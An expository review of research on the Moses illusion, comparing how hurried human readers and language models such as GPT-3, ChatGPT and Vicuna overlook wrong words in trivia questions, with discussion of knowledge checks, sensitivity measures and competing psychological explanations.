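# Do Language Models Overlook Semantic Anomalies the Way Hurried Human Readers Do?

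## What is a semantic illusion, and how is overlooking one measured?

A semantic illusion occurs when someone fails to notice a wrong word or claim in a text despite knowing enough to detect it. The standard example is the trivia question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even though most of them know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the effect in 1981, and others have since reproduced it with dozens of trivia questions, as Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. The wrong word is a semantic anomaly, meaning that it does not fit the facts or the rest of the text, although the sentence reads smoothly.

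For decades, researchers used the effect mainly to study memory and reading. It now also matters in practice, because companies and researchers use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to check, grade or monitor the text, code or actions of other language models. This material is nearly always fluent, and an error in it can look just like the Moses question, with a plausible name or number in place of the right one. A reviewer model that reads only for the gist will miss the error, however many facts it has learned.

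### The impostor design

Experimenters start with an answerable question and replace one word with an impostor. A strong impostor is close in meaning to the right word, and a weak impostor is more distant. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, prepared 20 such questions. They replaced Noah with Moses (strong) or Goliath (weak), Cinderella, in a question about the glass slipper, with Snow White or Pocahontas, and the avocados in guacamole with artichokes or cucumbers. To check the labels, they asked 25 people to rate how similar each distorted question was to the original, from 0 to 100. Strong versions averaged 38.7 and weak ones 23.2, and the strong version scored higher in all 20 pairs. Even a weak impostor has some connection to the right word, as Goliath and Noah are both biblical figures. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Noah with Nixon in the question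 about the Ark, the illusion disappeared.

Each participant saw only one version of a given question, and half of the questions were undistorted, so nobody could do well by objecting to everything. Each question had four answer options. For the Ark question they were "two", "three", "This question can't be answered in this form" and "Don't know". If the question names Noah, "two" is correct and rejecting the question is wrong; if it names Moses, the reverse is true. "Three" is always wrong and is included to detect guessing. In the first experiment, 86% of the errors people made on distorted questions under time pressure were answers of the "two" kind, whereas random clicking would have spread the errors evenly over the wrong options.

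In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of test to two chatbots. One item asked which famous comic strip features Snoopy as the black and white dog. The strong version replaced "dog" with "cat", and the weak version replaced it with "mouse". The researchers told the chatbots to answer the question, or to reply "wrong" if they found a semantic error, and gave an example of such an error.

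### Oversight or ignorance?

A person who answers "two" to the Moses question may have overlooked the wrong name or may never have known the right one. Experimenters therefore add a knowledge check, a separate question about the fact that the anomaly violates. For example, Speckmann and Unkelbach asked, "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"

Suppose three people take the test. Anna rejects the Moses question and later writes "Noah" on the knowledge check, so she detected the anomaly. Ben answers "two" and later also writes "Noah". He knew the fact but overlooked the anomaly, so he is the only one of the three who had a semantic illusion. Carl answers "two" and leaves the knowledge check blank. He doesn't know the fact, so we can't tell from his answer how carefully he read.

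Ben and Carl give the same wrong answer, but Ben might do better with more time, whereas Carl needs to learn about Noah. The distinction matters even more when comparing people with models, because the two may know very different amounts of trivia. Among people, at least, ignorance explains little of the effect. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment, participants passed the knowledge check 73.2% of the time, and excluding the questions whose check they failed lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

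The check is also imperfect. People are tired by the time they take it, and some who could recognise that Moses is wrong cannot produce "Noah" unprompted. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who miss an error in a distorted question become more likely to use it in answering later questions. Someone who knew about Noah before the experiment may therefore write "Moses" on the check, and the experimenter then counts a real illusion as ignorance. For this reason, Bottoms and colleagues think the usual analyses understate the illusion.

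With a language model, the tester can avoid this last problem easily by putting the knowledge check in a fresh conversation, which carries no trace of the distorted question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) went further by re-asking questions that a model had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and randomness settings without adding any hints. If at least one variant produced a correct answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If every variant produced a confident wrong answer, they called it a confabulation, meaning that the knowledge was absent or out of reach. They put cases with no correct answer but some admission of doubt in a separate class. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. Existing methods for correcting errors worked far better on illusions than on confabulations.

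Their term is broader than the psychologists', because it covers wrong answers to questions that contain no anomaly. Their test is also generous, because it counts one success among dozens of attempts as knowledge. One model answered the typical question in the illusion class correctly on only 17% of paraphrases, and the other on 13%. We probably wouldn't say that a person who could name Noah on one attempt in six knows the story. Re-asking is good at showing that a model has some knowledge of a fact, but a direct knowledge check, repeated a few times, is closer to what the human experiments require.

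### Shallow reading or silent repair

The best-known explanation of the lapse is good-enough processing. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, proposed that readers and listeners often process language only in part and end up with an incomplete meaning. Most earlier theories had assumed that people arrive at a complete and accurate one. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, argued that people build only as much meaning as they need to reply, act or nod politely, and that conversation rarely requires them to prove they understood every word. On this account, people who miss the error in the Moses question recognise a biblical figure and the story of the Ark, but stop processing before they register the difference between Moses and Noah.

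Researchers have cited this idea more often than they have tested it. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) examined 531 works citing the 2002 paper and found 21 that directly tested its main claims on healthy adults, with mixed results.

The main rival is rational inference. On this view the reader assumes that speakers make slips, works out what the speaker probably meant, and answers that. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, write the idea as

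p(intended | perceived) ∝ p(intended) × p(perceived | intended)

The left side is the probability that the speaker intended a certain sentence, given the perceived sentence. It is proportional to how likely anyone is to intend that sentence, multiplied by how likely a slip or noise is to turn it into the perceived one.

Some invented numbers illustrate this for the Ark question. Suppose that 99 in 100 people who ask it mean Noah, and one means the name they actually say. Suppose also that people who mean "Noah" say "Moses" once in 20 times and "Goliath" once in 1,000. When a listener hears "Moses", a slip has a weight of 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, against 0.01 for a literal question. The odds are about five to one in favor of a slip, so "two" is a sensible reply. For "Goliath", the odds are about ten to one in favor of a literal question. A rational listener would therefore overlook a wrong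 name that is similar to the right one and object to one that is not, which is also what one would expect of a shallow reader.

Warning people about distorted questions should help distinguish the two accounts. If listeners know that half the questions on a list are deliberately distorted, the odds in the Moses example become 20 to one against a slip, and a rational listener should stop making repairs. Speckmann and Unkelbach warned participants that some questions had no answer, and the illusion persisted. This is some evidence that rational inference is not the whole explanation, although they did not tell participants how many questions were distorted.

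Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, used awareness to distinguish readers who repair an error from those who read shallowly. Readers judged whether they understood each sentence and whether it was correct. Someone who knowingly repairs an error should answer that the sentence makes sense but is incorrect, while a shallow reader should call it correct. Paape argues that both processes compete within the same person. However, the study covered six other illusions, not the Moses question, and awareness does not separate the two processes cleanly, because Zhang and colleagues do not assume that repair is conscious. An unconscious repair leads to the same answer as shallow reading, so the impostor test alone cannot distinguish them. If a reviewer does either, the wrong word stays in the text and goes unreported.

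### Recall, false alarms and sensitivity

Evaluating a reviewer requires two rates, because a reviewer that flags everything will catch every error. Recall is the share of real errors the reviewer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items the reviewer reports as flawed.

In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, for example, 98 participants each answered 20 distorted and 20 sound questions. In the table, the answer "can't say" counts as reporting an error, every other answer counts as a pass, and the figures are averages per person.

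| | Reported as flawed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted questions | 7.88 | 12.12 | 20 |
| Sound questions | 2.12 | 17.88 | 20 |

Recall is 7.88 / 20, or 39%, and the false alarm rate is 2.12 / 20, or 11%. These figures count "don't know" as a pass. Leaving those answers out would raise recall to 43% and hardly change the false alarm rate.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), combines the two rates into one number:

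d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the counts above, d′ = −0.27 − (−1.25) = 0.98. This figure uses group averages; computing d′ for each person and then averaging could give a somewhat different result. A d′ of zero means the reviewer flags flawed and sound items equally often and so cannot tell them apart.

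Two reviewers with the same recall of 80% can differ widely in d′. If one raises false alarms on 10% of sound items, its d′ is 2.1. If the other does so on 60%, its d′ is only 0.6, because most of its recall reflects a tendency to flag items whether or not they are flawed. The measure assumes that the evidence for an error follows two normal curves of equal width, one for flawed items and one for sound ones. It also cannot be calculated when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This problem arises with models, as in Cai and colleagues' test, where ChatGPT's false alarm rate was 0.00. Testers then have to adjust the counts slightly or report the two rates side by side.

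The names of these rates can mislead. In medicine and security, a "positive" is usually what the test is looking for, which here would be an error. Some papers on reviewer models instead count sound outputs as positives. Their "true negative rate" is then the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects, which is the recall of errors, and their "true positive rate" measures only how often the reviewer accepts sound outputs.

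### How a language model reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. It learns these probabilities from a very large amount of text. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it in context. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. The model processes every token of the question, including "Moses", so it cannot miss the name by skipping it. It can still give the wrong answer if "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" together make "two" a very probable continuation. Kim and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which associations in the prompt make an answer seem to fit even where it conflicts with the facts.

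A model that answers at once goes straight from the question to "two". Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning model predicts each new token from the text so far, including those steps, so it can write down who was on the Ark, return to the question and find the mismatch. It can also fail to backtrack and keep elaborating a flawed premise, as models did in research that Kim and colleagues cite.

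### What would count as reading like a hurried person

Because people and models work so differently, they must be compared by their patterns of error. A model overlooks anomalies as a hurried person does if it has the relevant knowledge, misses a wrong word more often when it is close in meaning to the right one, and makes fewer of these errors when it attends more closely.

The model's knowledge must be checked first, because ignorance can produce the same effect as an impostor's closeness to the correct name. Someone with a hazy memory of the Bible may be sure that Goliath had no ark but unsure about Moses. That person will accept Moses, the strong impostor, more often than Goliath, the weak one, without overlooking anything they knew. The effect of closeness is therefore informative only for questions on which the model has passed a knowledge check. A model that passes this check but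 accepts Goliath as readily as Moses has some other weakness, perhaps a tendency to answer whatever it is asked.

Tests of attention also need a control, because a prompt that warns of errors may just make a model reject more questions of every kind. If attention helps, d′ should rise, not just recall. Removing the deadline and a distracting memory task had this effect on Beucler and colleagues' participants, who caught 30.1% of strong impostors instead of 13.5% and did no worse on the sound questions. For a model, the nearest equivalents of extra time are room to write out its reasoning, an instruction to check the question before answering, or a prompt that directs it to the suspect word.

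## When and why do human readers miss the wrong word?

Most later studies build on three experiments that Erickson and Mattson ran in 1981. In the first, participants saw questions one at a time on a computer screen, for five seconds each. Four of the questions contained a wrong word, and the researchers warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still answered those four as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the facts.

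In the second experiment, participants marked statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and the illusion rate fell to 26.5%. Unlike in the first experiment, the wrong name came at the start, and participants judged a statement instead of answering a question. Büttner (2002) later tested these two changes separately in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis on semantic illusions. Questions produced more illusions than statements did, but the position of the wrong word made no significant difference. This makes sense if people read for what they need. They can work out "two" without considering who took the animals, but they have to consider the whole statement to judge whether it is true.

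The third experiment compared impostors that resembled the right word in meaning with others that resembled it in sound. In Büttner's table of early results, the illusion rates are 33% to 36% for similar meanings and 13.5% for similar sounds. The 13.5% is misleading because it averages only four questions, with rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%, so one item accounts for almost all of it. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3% for the related names in this experiment, but that is also the figure for the first experiment and may be a mistake.

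### What makes an impostor hard to spot

Later researchers used more questions and measured the effect of closeness more precisely. Hannon and Daneman (2001) had participants read sentences aloud from a screen and respond as quickly as they could. They varied how close the impostor was to the right word (weak or strong) and how strongly the rest of the sentence pointed to that word (thin or rich context). According to Büttner's table, participants responded correctly to 68% of the sentences when the impostor was weak and the context thin, and to 53% when the impostor was strong and the context rich. A strong impostor lowered detection by 11 or 12 percentage points, whereas a rich context lowered it by only three or four.

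Researchers can also create the association that makes an impostor harder to notice. Before testing their participants, van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) had them learn pairs of words, each linking a concept from a test sentence with the impostor in that sentence. This raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for distant names and from 30% to 44% for close ones. Participants learned nothing new about who had done what, so an impostor can become harder to notice merely because readers have seen it with the other words before.

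Readers also miss the wrong word more often when the sentence draws attention to something else. In French, Brédart and Modolo (1988) found an illusion rate of only 9.2% for statements of the form "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". The rate was 34.1% when the opening phrase highlighted the animals instead. The two versions also differ in grammar, so Brédart and Docquier (1989) kept the grammar constant and put one word in underlined capitals. The illusion rate was 13.5% when they marked the wrong name and 31.7% when they marked another word. Errors are also harder to find in subordinate clauses. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs, such as a claim that doctors used rats for bloodletting. People found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% in subordinate clauses.

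Emphasis helps partly by making readers more suspicious. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) had participants study the true facts before the test, with the crucial name in capitals. As Büttner recounts, these participants caught more wrong names but also objected to more questions that contained no error. They had become more willing to object, but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Using capitals in the test question itself improved people's ability to tell them apart and also made them more suspicious.

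Readers can also miss a wrong word because it fits the situation. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of an air crash. Spotting the problem takes no special knowledge, since survivors are alive, but only 60% of participants in the first experiment noticed it. When the question was about burying the "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", only 17.5% did. Being alive is part of the meaning of "survivor", whereas these other words only presuppose it. Adding "surviving" to them raised detection to 66%. When the question was about the "surviving dead", only 23% of people objected to the contradiction, presumably because "dead" fits a question about burial so well that they hardly considered "surviving".

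Barton and Sanford then varied the accident. Averaged over four wordings, 80% of people noticed the problem when the survivors came from a bicycle accident, but only 37% did when they came from an air crash, in which people expect deaths. The gap remained when the accident was mentioned after the word "survivors", so readers don't seem to work out the full meaning of each word before moving on to the next. Relevant detail could also distract them. Detection was 76% with no added detail or an irrelevant one, such as that the crash happened last week, but fell to 49% when the detail was relevant to the place of burial, such as that the survivors were mostly European.

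### Why a reader who knows better still answers "two"

Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested whether people notice the wrong name and politely ignore it. They asked participants either to report any wrong word (the "literal" task) or to overlook small errors and answer the question the speaker presumably meant (the "gist" task). Participants found the gist task easier. If they had noticed every error, the literal task should have been at least as easy, because they would only have had to say what they had seen. In Büttner's table, participants got about 76% of the gist answers right, against 42% to 62% of the literal ones, and answered faster in the gist task.

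Speckmann and Unkelbach's multiple-choice results are also evidence against the politeness explanation. Participants always saw an option to reject the question, so they had no reason to think an objection would be unwelcome, yet the illusion persisted. These results make deliberate courtesy an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out that readers unconsciously repair the question, as rational inference allows.

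Readers seem to take in the wrong word even when they fail to notice that it is wrong. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud before answering, and the illusion persisted. Reder and Kusbit displayed questions one word at a time and measured how long people spent on each word. If people missed wrong words by skimming over them, they should have spent less time on the ones they missed than on the ones they caught, but the times did not differ.

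Readers also don't seem to miss the wrong word because they fail to recall the right fact. Reder and Kusbit had participants study sentences such as "Clark Kent becomes Superman when he changes in a phone booth", then asked them who Clark Kent becomes when he changes in a toll booth. Studying the facts raised correct responses in the literal task from 56% to 69%, and memorising them raised correct responses from 36% to 59%. But the illusion rate, which Büttner gives for the two experiments together, fell only from 35% to 31%, so learning the facts did little to help people notice when a question contradicted them. Much of the gain in correct responses apparently came from fewer "don't know" answers.

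Reder and Kusbit therefore concluded that the comparison between the question and memory is itself incomplete. They called this partial matching. For the Ark question, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" bring back the stored fact that Noah took two of each.
2. The reader compares the question with this fact by its features, not word for word. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, so most of the features agree.
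3. If the agreement is good enough, the reader stops comparing and answers "two" from the stored fact.
4. If the agreement is too poor, the reader inspects the question more closely and may find the error.

Tolerating inexact matches is useful in ordinary life because what people hear is rarely exactly what they remember. A listener who insisted on a perfect match would have trouble with every mispronounced name.

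The partial-matching account explains most of the evidence above. When the wrong word is similar to the right one, the two share more features, so the comparison is more likely to stop too early. Highlighting a word gives its mismatches more weight. Adding words that fit the stored fact should make the error harder to notice, and in Reder and Kusbit's literal task, correct responses fell from 62% to 42% when the question contained more of these words. Speckmann and Unkelbach, citing Cantor and Marsh (2017), report that expertise reduces the illusion. Partial matching may explain this because experts know more features that distinguish two similar names, so the shared features make up a smaller part of the total.

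The last experiment by Kamas and colleagues is a more direct test. Just before each distorted question, they asked another question that drew attention to a difference between the impostor and the right word, to a similarity between them, or to something irrelevant. For Moses, a question about the difference might ask who received the Ten Commandments. The illusion rate was 30% after questions about differences, 41% after questions about similarities and 42% after irrelevant ones. This time people became better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, and their general readiness to object didn't change. Partial matching predicts this result, but rational inference doesn't obviously explain it, because reminding a listener of what Moses did doesn't make it less likely that the speaker said "Moses" by mistake.

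Reder and Cleeremans (1990) also modeled partial matching with a small artificial neural network. As Büttner explains, they trained the network on correct statements, such as the one about Noah, and represented similar names by overlapping patterns of activity. When "Moses" replaces "Noah" and the number is missing, such a network can still fill in "two" because the names' patterns overlap enough. The model accounts for the gist task well, but it cannot distinguish a question that contains an error from one whose answer is unknown, as the literal task requires.

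Partial matching explains the burial question less easily, because people have no stored fact about where survivors are buried. Barton and Sanford proposed that readers instead check a word against a role in a familiar scenario. In the air crash question, that role is the victims of a disaster, and "survivors" fits it well enough that readers may not work out what the word implies. This is still partial matching, but against an expectation rather than a fact. It would also make sense for a rational listener, who knows that someone asking about burial after an air crash probably means the dead.

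Hannon and Daneman's results suggest that more than one process is involved. How well people could combine new information with what they already knew better predicted who caught strong impostors in thin contexts, while how much they could hold in mind while reading better predicted who caught impostors in rich contexts. Another weakness of the partial matching theory is that it doesn't specify in advance how much agreement is enough for readers to accept a word, so it is much better at predicting which of two questions will fool more people than how many people either will fool.

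*The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (Shafto and MacKay, 2000) proposed a theory in which the sound of a name also matters. The theory predicts an "Armstrong illusion", in which people accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, even though they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician and Neil Armstrong was the astronaut. It also predicts a stronger "mega-Moses" illusion when the names are similar in both sound and meaning. For instance, Shafto and MacKay replaced Andrew Johnson with Lyndon Johnson in a question about the 1868 impeachment trial. The two men share a surname, and each became president after his predecessor was assassinated.

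As predicted, the Armstrong illusion was as common as the Moses illusion, and the combined version was more common than either. In Büttner's table, people responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 70% of those with a Moses-type impostor and 51% of those with a mega-Moses impostor. These experiments didn't check whether people knew the relevant facts, so some errors may reflect ignorance.

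Büttner objects that Louis and Neil Armstrong share more than sound, since both are famous Americans, and that the surname on its own fits the moon landing perfectly. Three of Erickson and Mattson's four sound-alikes fooled almost nobody, which also suggests that sound does little by itself. Similar sound probably makes a wrong word harder to notice when the word already fits. Partial matching could account for this if sound is one of the features readers compare.

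### Is hurry to blame?

Many psychologists have explained the illusion as a failure of slow, deliberate thinking to correct a fast, careless answer, and some evidence supports them. In *A process-dissociation analysis of semantic illusions*, Mata, Ferreira and Reis (2013) distinguished controlled checking of a sentence against memory from automatic processes. Beucler and colleagues cite this paper among experiments in which people fell for the illusion more often when a second task occupied their attention.

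Instructions can also affect how often readers miss the wrong word. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) found an illusion rate of 32.9% when they told people to be both fast and accurate, and 18.3% when they told them to care only about accuracy. But the second group also rejected more questions with nothing wrong in them, so at least part of the improvement came from being more suspicious of questions in general.

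Beucler and colleagues designed a more direct test. Each of 100 participants answered every question twice, first within five seconds while remembering the positions of four crosses in a grid, and then with no time limit. The experimenters discarded any trial in which a participant missed the deadline or forgot the crosses. A second experiment, with another 100 people, cut the limit to four seconds and used a harder memory task. The table shows the results for the distorted questions.

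| First answer → final answer | Five-second limit | Four-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 62.9% | 64.2% |
| Wrong → right | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| Right → right | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Right → wrong | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Extra time helped, but not much. People used it to correct about one in five of their initial errors in the first experiment and about one in four in the second. Even with unlimited time, they missed nearly two thirds of the impostors. Reluctance to change an earlier answer does not seem to explain this, because a separate group that answered only once, with no time limit or memory task, was about as accurate over all questions (63.9%) as participants in the first experiment were in their final answers (64.9%).

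People sometimes saw at once that the name was wrong, contrary to the traditional view that this always takes deliberate thought. Among people who rejected at least one distorted question after thinking, an average of 46.1% of their correct final answers had already been correct in the fast first round. Under the stricter limit this share fell to 28.1%, which suggests that some of the fast successes in the first experiment did involve a little deliberation.

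People were less confident in their fast answers when they missed the error in a distorted question than when they correctly answered a sound one. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 72.1 compared with 90.3 in the first experiment, and 70.7 compared with 87 in the second. Beucler and colleagues conclude that people often sense a problem even when they answer "two", and that the right name becomes active in their minds to some degree. People who later corrected themselves had been much less confident in their first answer than people who stuck to it, so this doubt may prompt a second look.

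The comparison is slightly uneven, however, because it includes only the sound questions that people answered correctly, which they probably knew well. These experiments also didn't check what people knew, so some of the wrong answers to distorted questions must have come from people who knew the fact only vaguely and would have been unsure anyway. The doubt was also mild, since people were far less confident when they got a sound question wrong (39.7 in the first experiment), usually because they didn't know the answer. When a third experiment compared strong and weak impostors directly, closeness changed how many people noticed the error but had no significant effect on the confidence of those who missed it. Confidence is only an indirect sign of noticing, and researchers have also looked for more direct signs in eye movements and brain activity.

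### Money and awkward fonts

If people miss the wrong word because they don't bother to read carefully, paying them for correct answers should help. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with 613 students in total. One group received only a flat fee. The other two also gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while answering "don't know" cost nothing. In the 30-cent group, a perfect score on the 40 questions added €12 to the fee.

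Over both experiments, the unpaid group gave the "two" kind of answer to 8.92 of the 20 distorted questions, and the best-paid group gave it to 7.78, a small but statistically reliable difference. The number of distorted questions they rejected rose only from 8.75 to 9.13 (recall of 44% and 46%), while "don't know" answers to these questions rose from 1.75 to 2.37. The false alarm rate was 11% in both groups, and sensitivity, calculated from these averages, was about 1.1 in both. Payment mostly made people more cautious about guessing, not better at noticing errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that laziness plays a minor role, and that a partial match is enough to trigger the wrong answer even in people who are trying hard to avoid it.

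A simple, well-known remedy is to print the question in a font that is hard to read. Song and Schwarz (2008) found that people then noticed the error more often. In *Is less readable liked better?*, Gao, Dera and colleagues (2019) recount the usual explanation: an awkward font disrupts easy reading and makes people process the sentence more deeply. They also point to studies with contrary findings.

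Their own experiments, in which 513 people read Dutch poems, offer little support for the general idea. They expected a hard font to make readers appreciate difficult poems more, by slowing them down, but it didn't. Enjoying a poem is a very different task from spotting a wrong name, so this is weak evidence about the Moses illusion. The weak effect of payment is a better reason for doubt. If €12 hardly improves detection, an ugly font probably wouldn't improve it much by making people try harder. A font might instead make readers suspicious. Speckmann and Unkelbach mention an experiment by Lee, Kim and Schwarz (2015) in which even a "fishy" smell reduced the illusion.

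### Does depth follow the task?

According to the good-enough processing account, people read as deeply as the task requires. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues found good evidence for this in the Moses illusion. They asked some participants to answer the questions and others to look for wrong words. Büttner reports that the participants answering questions were faster when the wrong name was similar to the correct one than when it was less similar. Those looking for wrong words detected 38.8% of the similar names and 58.6% of the less similar ones.

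In a further experiment, van Jaarsveld and colleagues varied the position of the impostor. When people only had to answer the question, a semantically distant name at the beginning slowed them down more than a close one did. At the end of the question, it made no difference which they saw, apparently because they already had the gist and were paying little attention to the remaining words. When people had to judge whether a statement was true, they detected more distant impostors than close ones in either position, as one would expect if they were processing the whole sentence.

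The wider evidence for good-enough processing is less consistent. Frances reviewed twenty years of research and divided the theory into three claims: readers leave ambiguities unresolved, they rely on rules of thumb instead of a full grammatical analysis, and they process deeply only if the task requires it. Given the mixed results, Frances called for more precise predictions.

Eleven of the 21 studies in the review concern ambiguity. In "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public", for example, either woman could have scratched herself. People read such sentences faster than versions with only one possible meaning, which suggests that they didn't bother to decide who was meant. But other researchers fitted statistical models to the same data and concluded that readers rarely left the meaning undecided, and that doing so could not explain most of the wrong answers.

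Studies of sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", are similarly hard to interpret. People often still believe afterward that Anna dressed the baby, as if they had never fully replaced their first interpretation. But in a Czech experiment with misleading sentences, people also made more mistakes unrelated to the first interpretation, so they may simply have found the sentences hard.

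An experiment on words with two meanings gives the claim about the task better support. Participants read sentences in which "bank" meant the side of a river, and the clue to this meaning, a long swim, came either before or after the word. Later they heard "bank" and gave the first related word that came to mind. If the clue had come first, the sentence reliably made them more likely to think of rivers. If it had come afterwards, this happened only when their reading task was to decide whether another word was related to the sentence, which required deeper processing. Readers who only had to understand the sentence seem not to have gone back and revised their interpretation of the word. Speckmann and Unkelbach's payments may have had so little effect because they only gave people more reason to avoid mistakes, whereas the researchers here and in van Jaarsveld's experiments changed what people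 had to do with the sentence.

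## Do language models fall for the questions that fool people?

In 2023, two research groups reported tests of language models on questions like the one about Moses, with results that look contradictory. ChatGPT caught about three quarters of the errors in one test and fewer than a fifth in the other. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for the difference still matter to anyone designing such a test.

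### Fifty new trick questions

For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) had freelance assistants who did not know the hypothesis write 50 questions with a hidden error. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família church in Madrid (it is in Barcelona), and another asked how many dwarves befriended Cinderella. The researchers put the questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scored the answers by hand, counting an answer as correct if it pointed out the error.

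If a model replied "Antoni Gaudí" to the question about the church, the researchers reset it and asked where the Sagrada Família is. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model answered this second question correctly. Otherwise they put the first answer in a third category, with nonsense and other mistakes.

They also recruited 500 people online and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. Each person answered one of the 50 illusions and three arithmetic puzzles. The table shows results for people and eight of the ten models. These results come from an earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), which the researchers later updated to include GPT-4.

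| | Caught the error | Fell for the illusion | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-3-babbage | 2% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3-curie | 4% | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-3-davinci-001 | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| People | 26% | 64% | 14% |

The figures for people add up to 104%, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.

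The smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions or lacked the facts. Larger models fell for more of the illusions, which makes sense, because a question about the Ark can only mislead someone who knows the story. The rate then dropped with ChatGPT. OpenAI had made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two were probably similar in size and factual knowledge, yet ChatGPT-3.5 caught 74% of the errors and davinci-003 caught only 18%.

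ChatGPT's answers to the illusions contained no written-out steps, so it did not achieve this by reasoning at length. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from its training on human feedback, in which people wrote example conversations and ranked the model's replies. Perhaps this training taught the model to correct users instead of just supplying the expected answer. OpenAI had published too little about the training for outsiders to check this.

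### Did people get the same knowledge check?

The researchers apparently didn't check whether people knew the relevant facts, since they describe that check only for the models. After the four tasks, they asked people about outside help but not about the facts. The 64% therefore includes some people who didn't know, for example, where the Sagrada Família is. Ignorance made little difference in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment, but that experiment used different questions.

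This affects the comparison with davinci-003, which at 72% seems to have been fooled slightly more often than people. A knowledge check would have lowered the human figure and widened the gap. But the gap of eight percentage points is only four questions out of 50, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to say that davinci-003 did about as badly as people and that both versions of ChatGPT did far better.

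The check was also fairly easy to pass. Ten of the 50 check questions had only two possible answers, such as "Do penguins live in the Arctic?", so a model that guessed would pass half of them. Another question was what plants release when they breathe. It was meant to test whether the model knew that photosynthesis produces oxygen, but "carbon dioxide" is a good answer to the question as worded. Some of the errors the researchers counted as illusions, especially in the smaller models, may therefore have come from a lack of knowledge.

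### Telling the model to look for errors

The researchers then tried to make davinci-003 more careful by adding the sentence "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" to each question. The share of errors it caught rose from 18% to 54%, and illusions fell from 72% to 28%. Other wrong answers rose from 10% to 18%.

Worked examples had a similar effect. When the researchers put ten or more of the other illusions and their correct responses before each question, the model caught over 64% of the errors.

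Both results suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and could use it when prompted. But all 50 questions and every worked example contained an error, so the false alarm rate is unknown and it is unclear how much of the gain came from better detection.

### The test with one-word answers

Cai and colleagues did include questions without an anomaly. They took 54 questions from Hannon and Daneman's experiment on people, each written with either the correct word, a strong impostor or a weak impostor, and ran every question 1,000 times. They tested a January 2023 version of ChatGPT and a much smaller open model, Vicuna.

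ChatGPT reported an error in 13% of the questions with strong impostors, 17% of those with weak ones and almost none of the sound questions. Vicuna reported an error in about 2% of the questions with either kind of impostor. In Hannon and Daneman's experiment, people responded correctly to more than half of the distorted sentences.

The difference between 13% and 17% is in the same direction as in people, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT also tends to overlook impostors that are close in meaning to the right word. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they left out two questions that had appeared as examples in earlier papers (p = .109, compared with .036 before). Running each question 1,000 times doesn't help much, because it precisely measures the model's response to those 54 questions but not to others. Vicuna's results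 are even harder to interpret. The statistical analysis found that it reported weak impostors significantly more often than strong ones, but the raw averages differ slightly in the opposite direction.

### Why ChatGPT did so well in one test and so badly in the other

The two tests differed in nearly every respect.

| | New questions | Hannon and Daneman's questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT version | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, later in 2023 | January 2023 |
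| Requested reply | Any answer | One word, or "wrong" |
| What counted as a catch | Pointing out the error in any way | Only "wrong" |
| Strong and weak impostors | No | Yes |
| Sound questions | No | Yes |
| Knowledge check | For models only | No |
| Errors caught | 74% and 88% | 13% (strong) and 17% (weak) |

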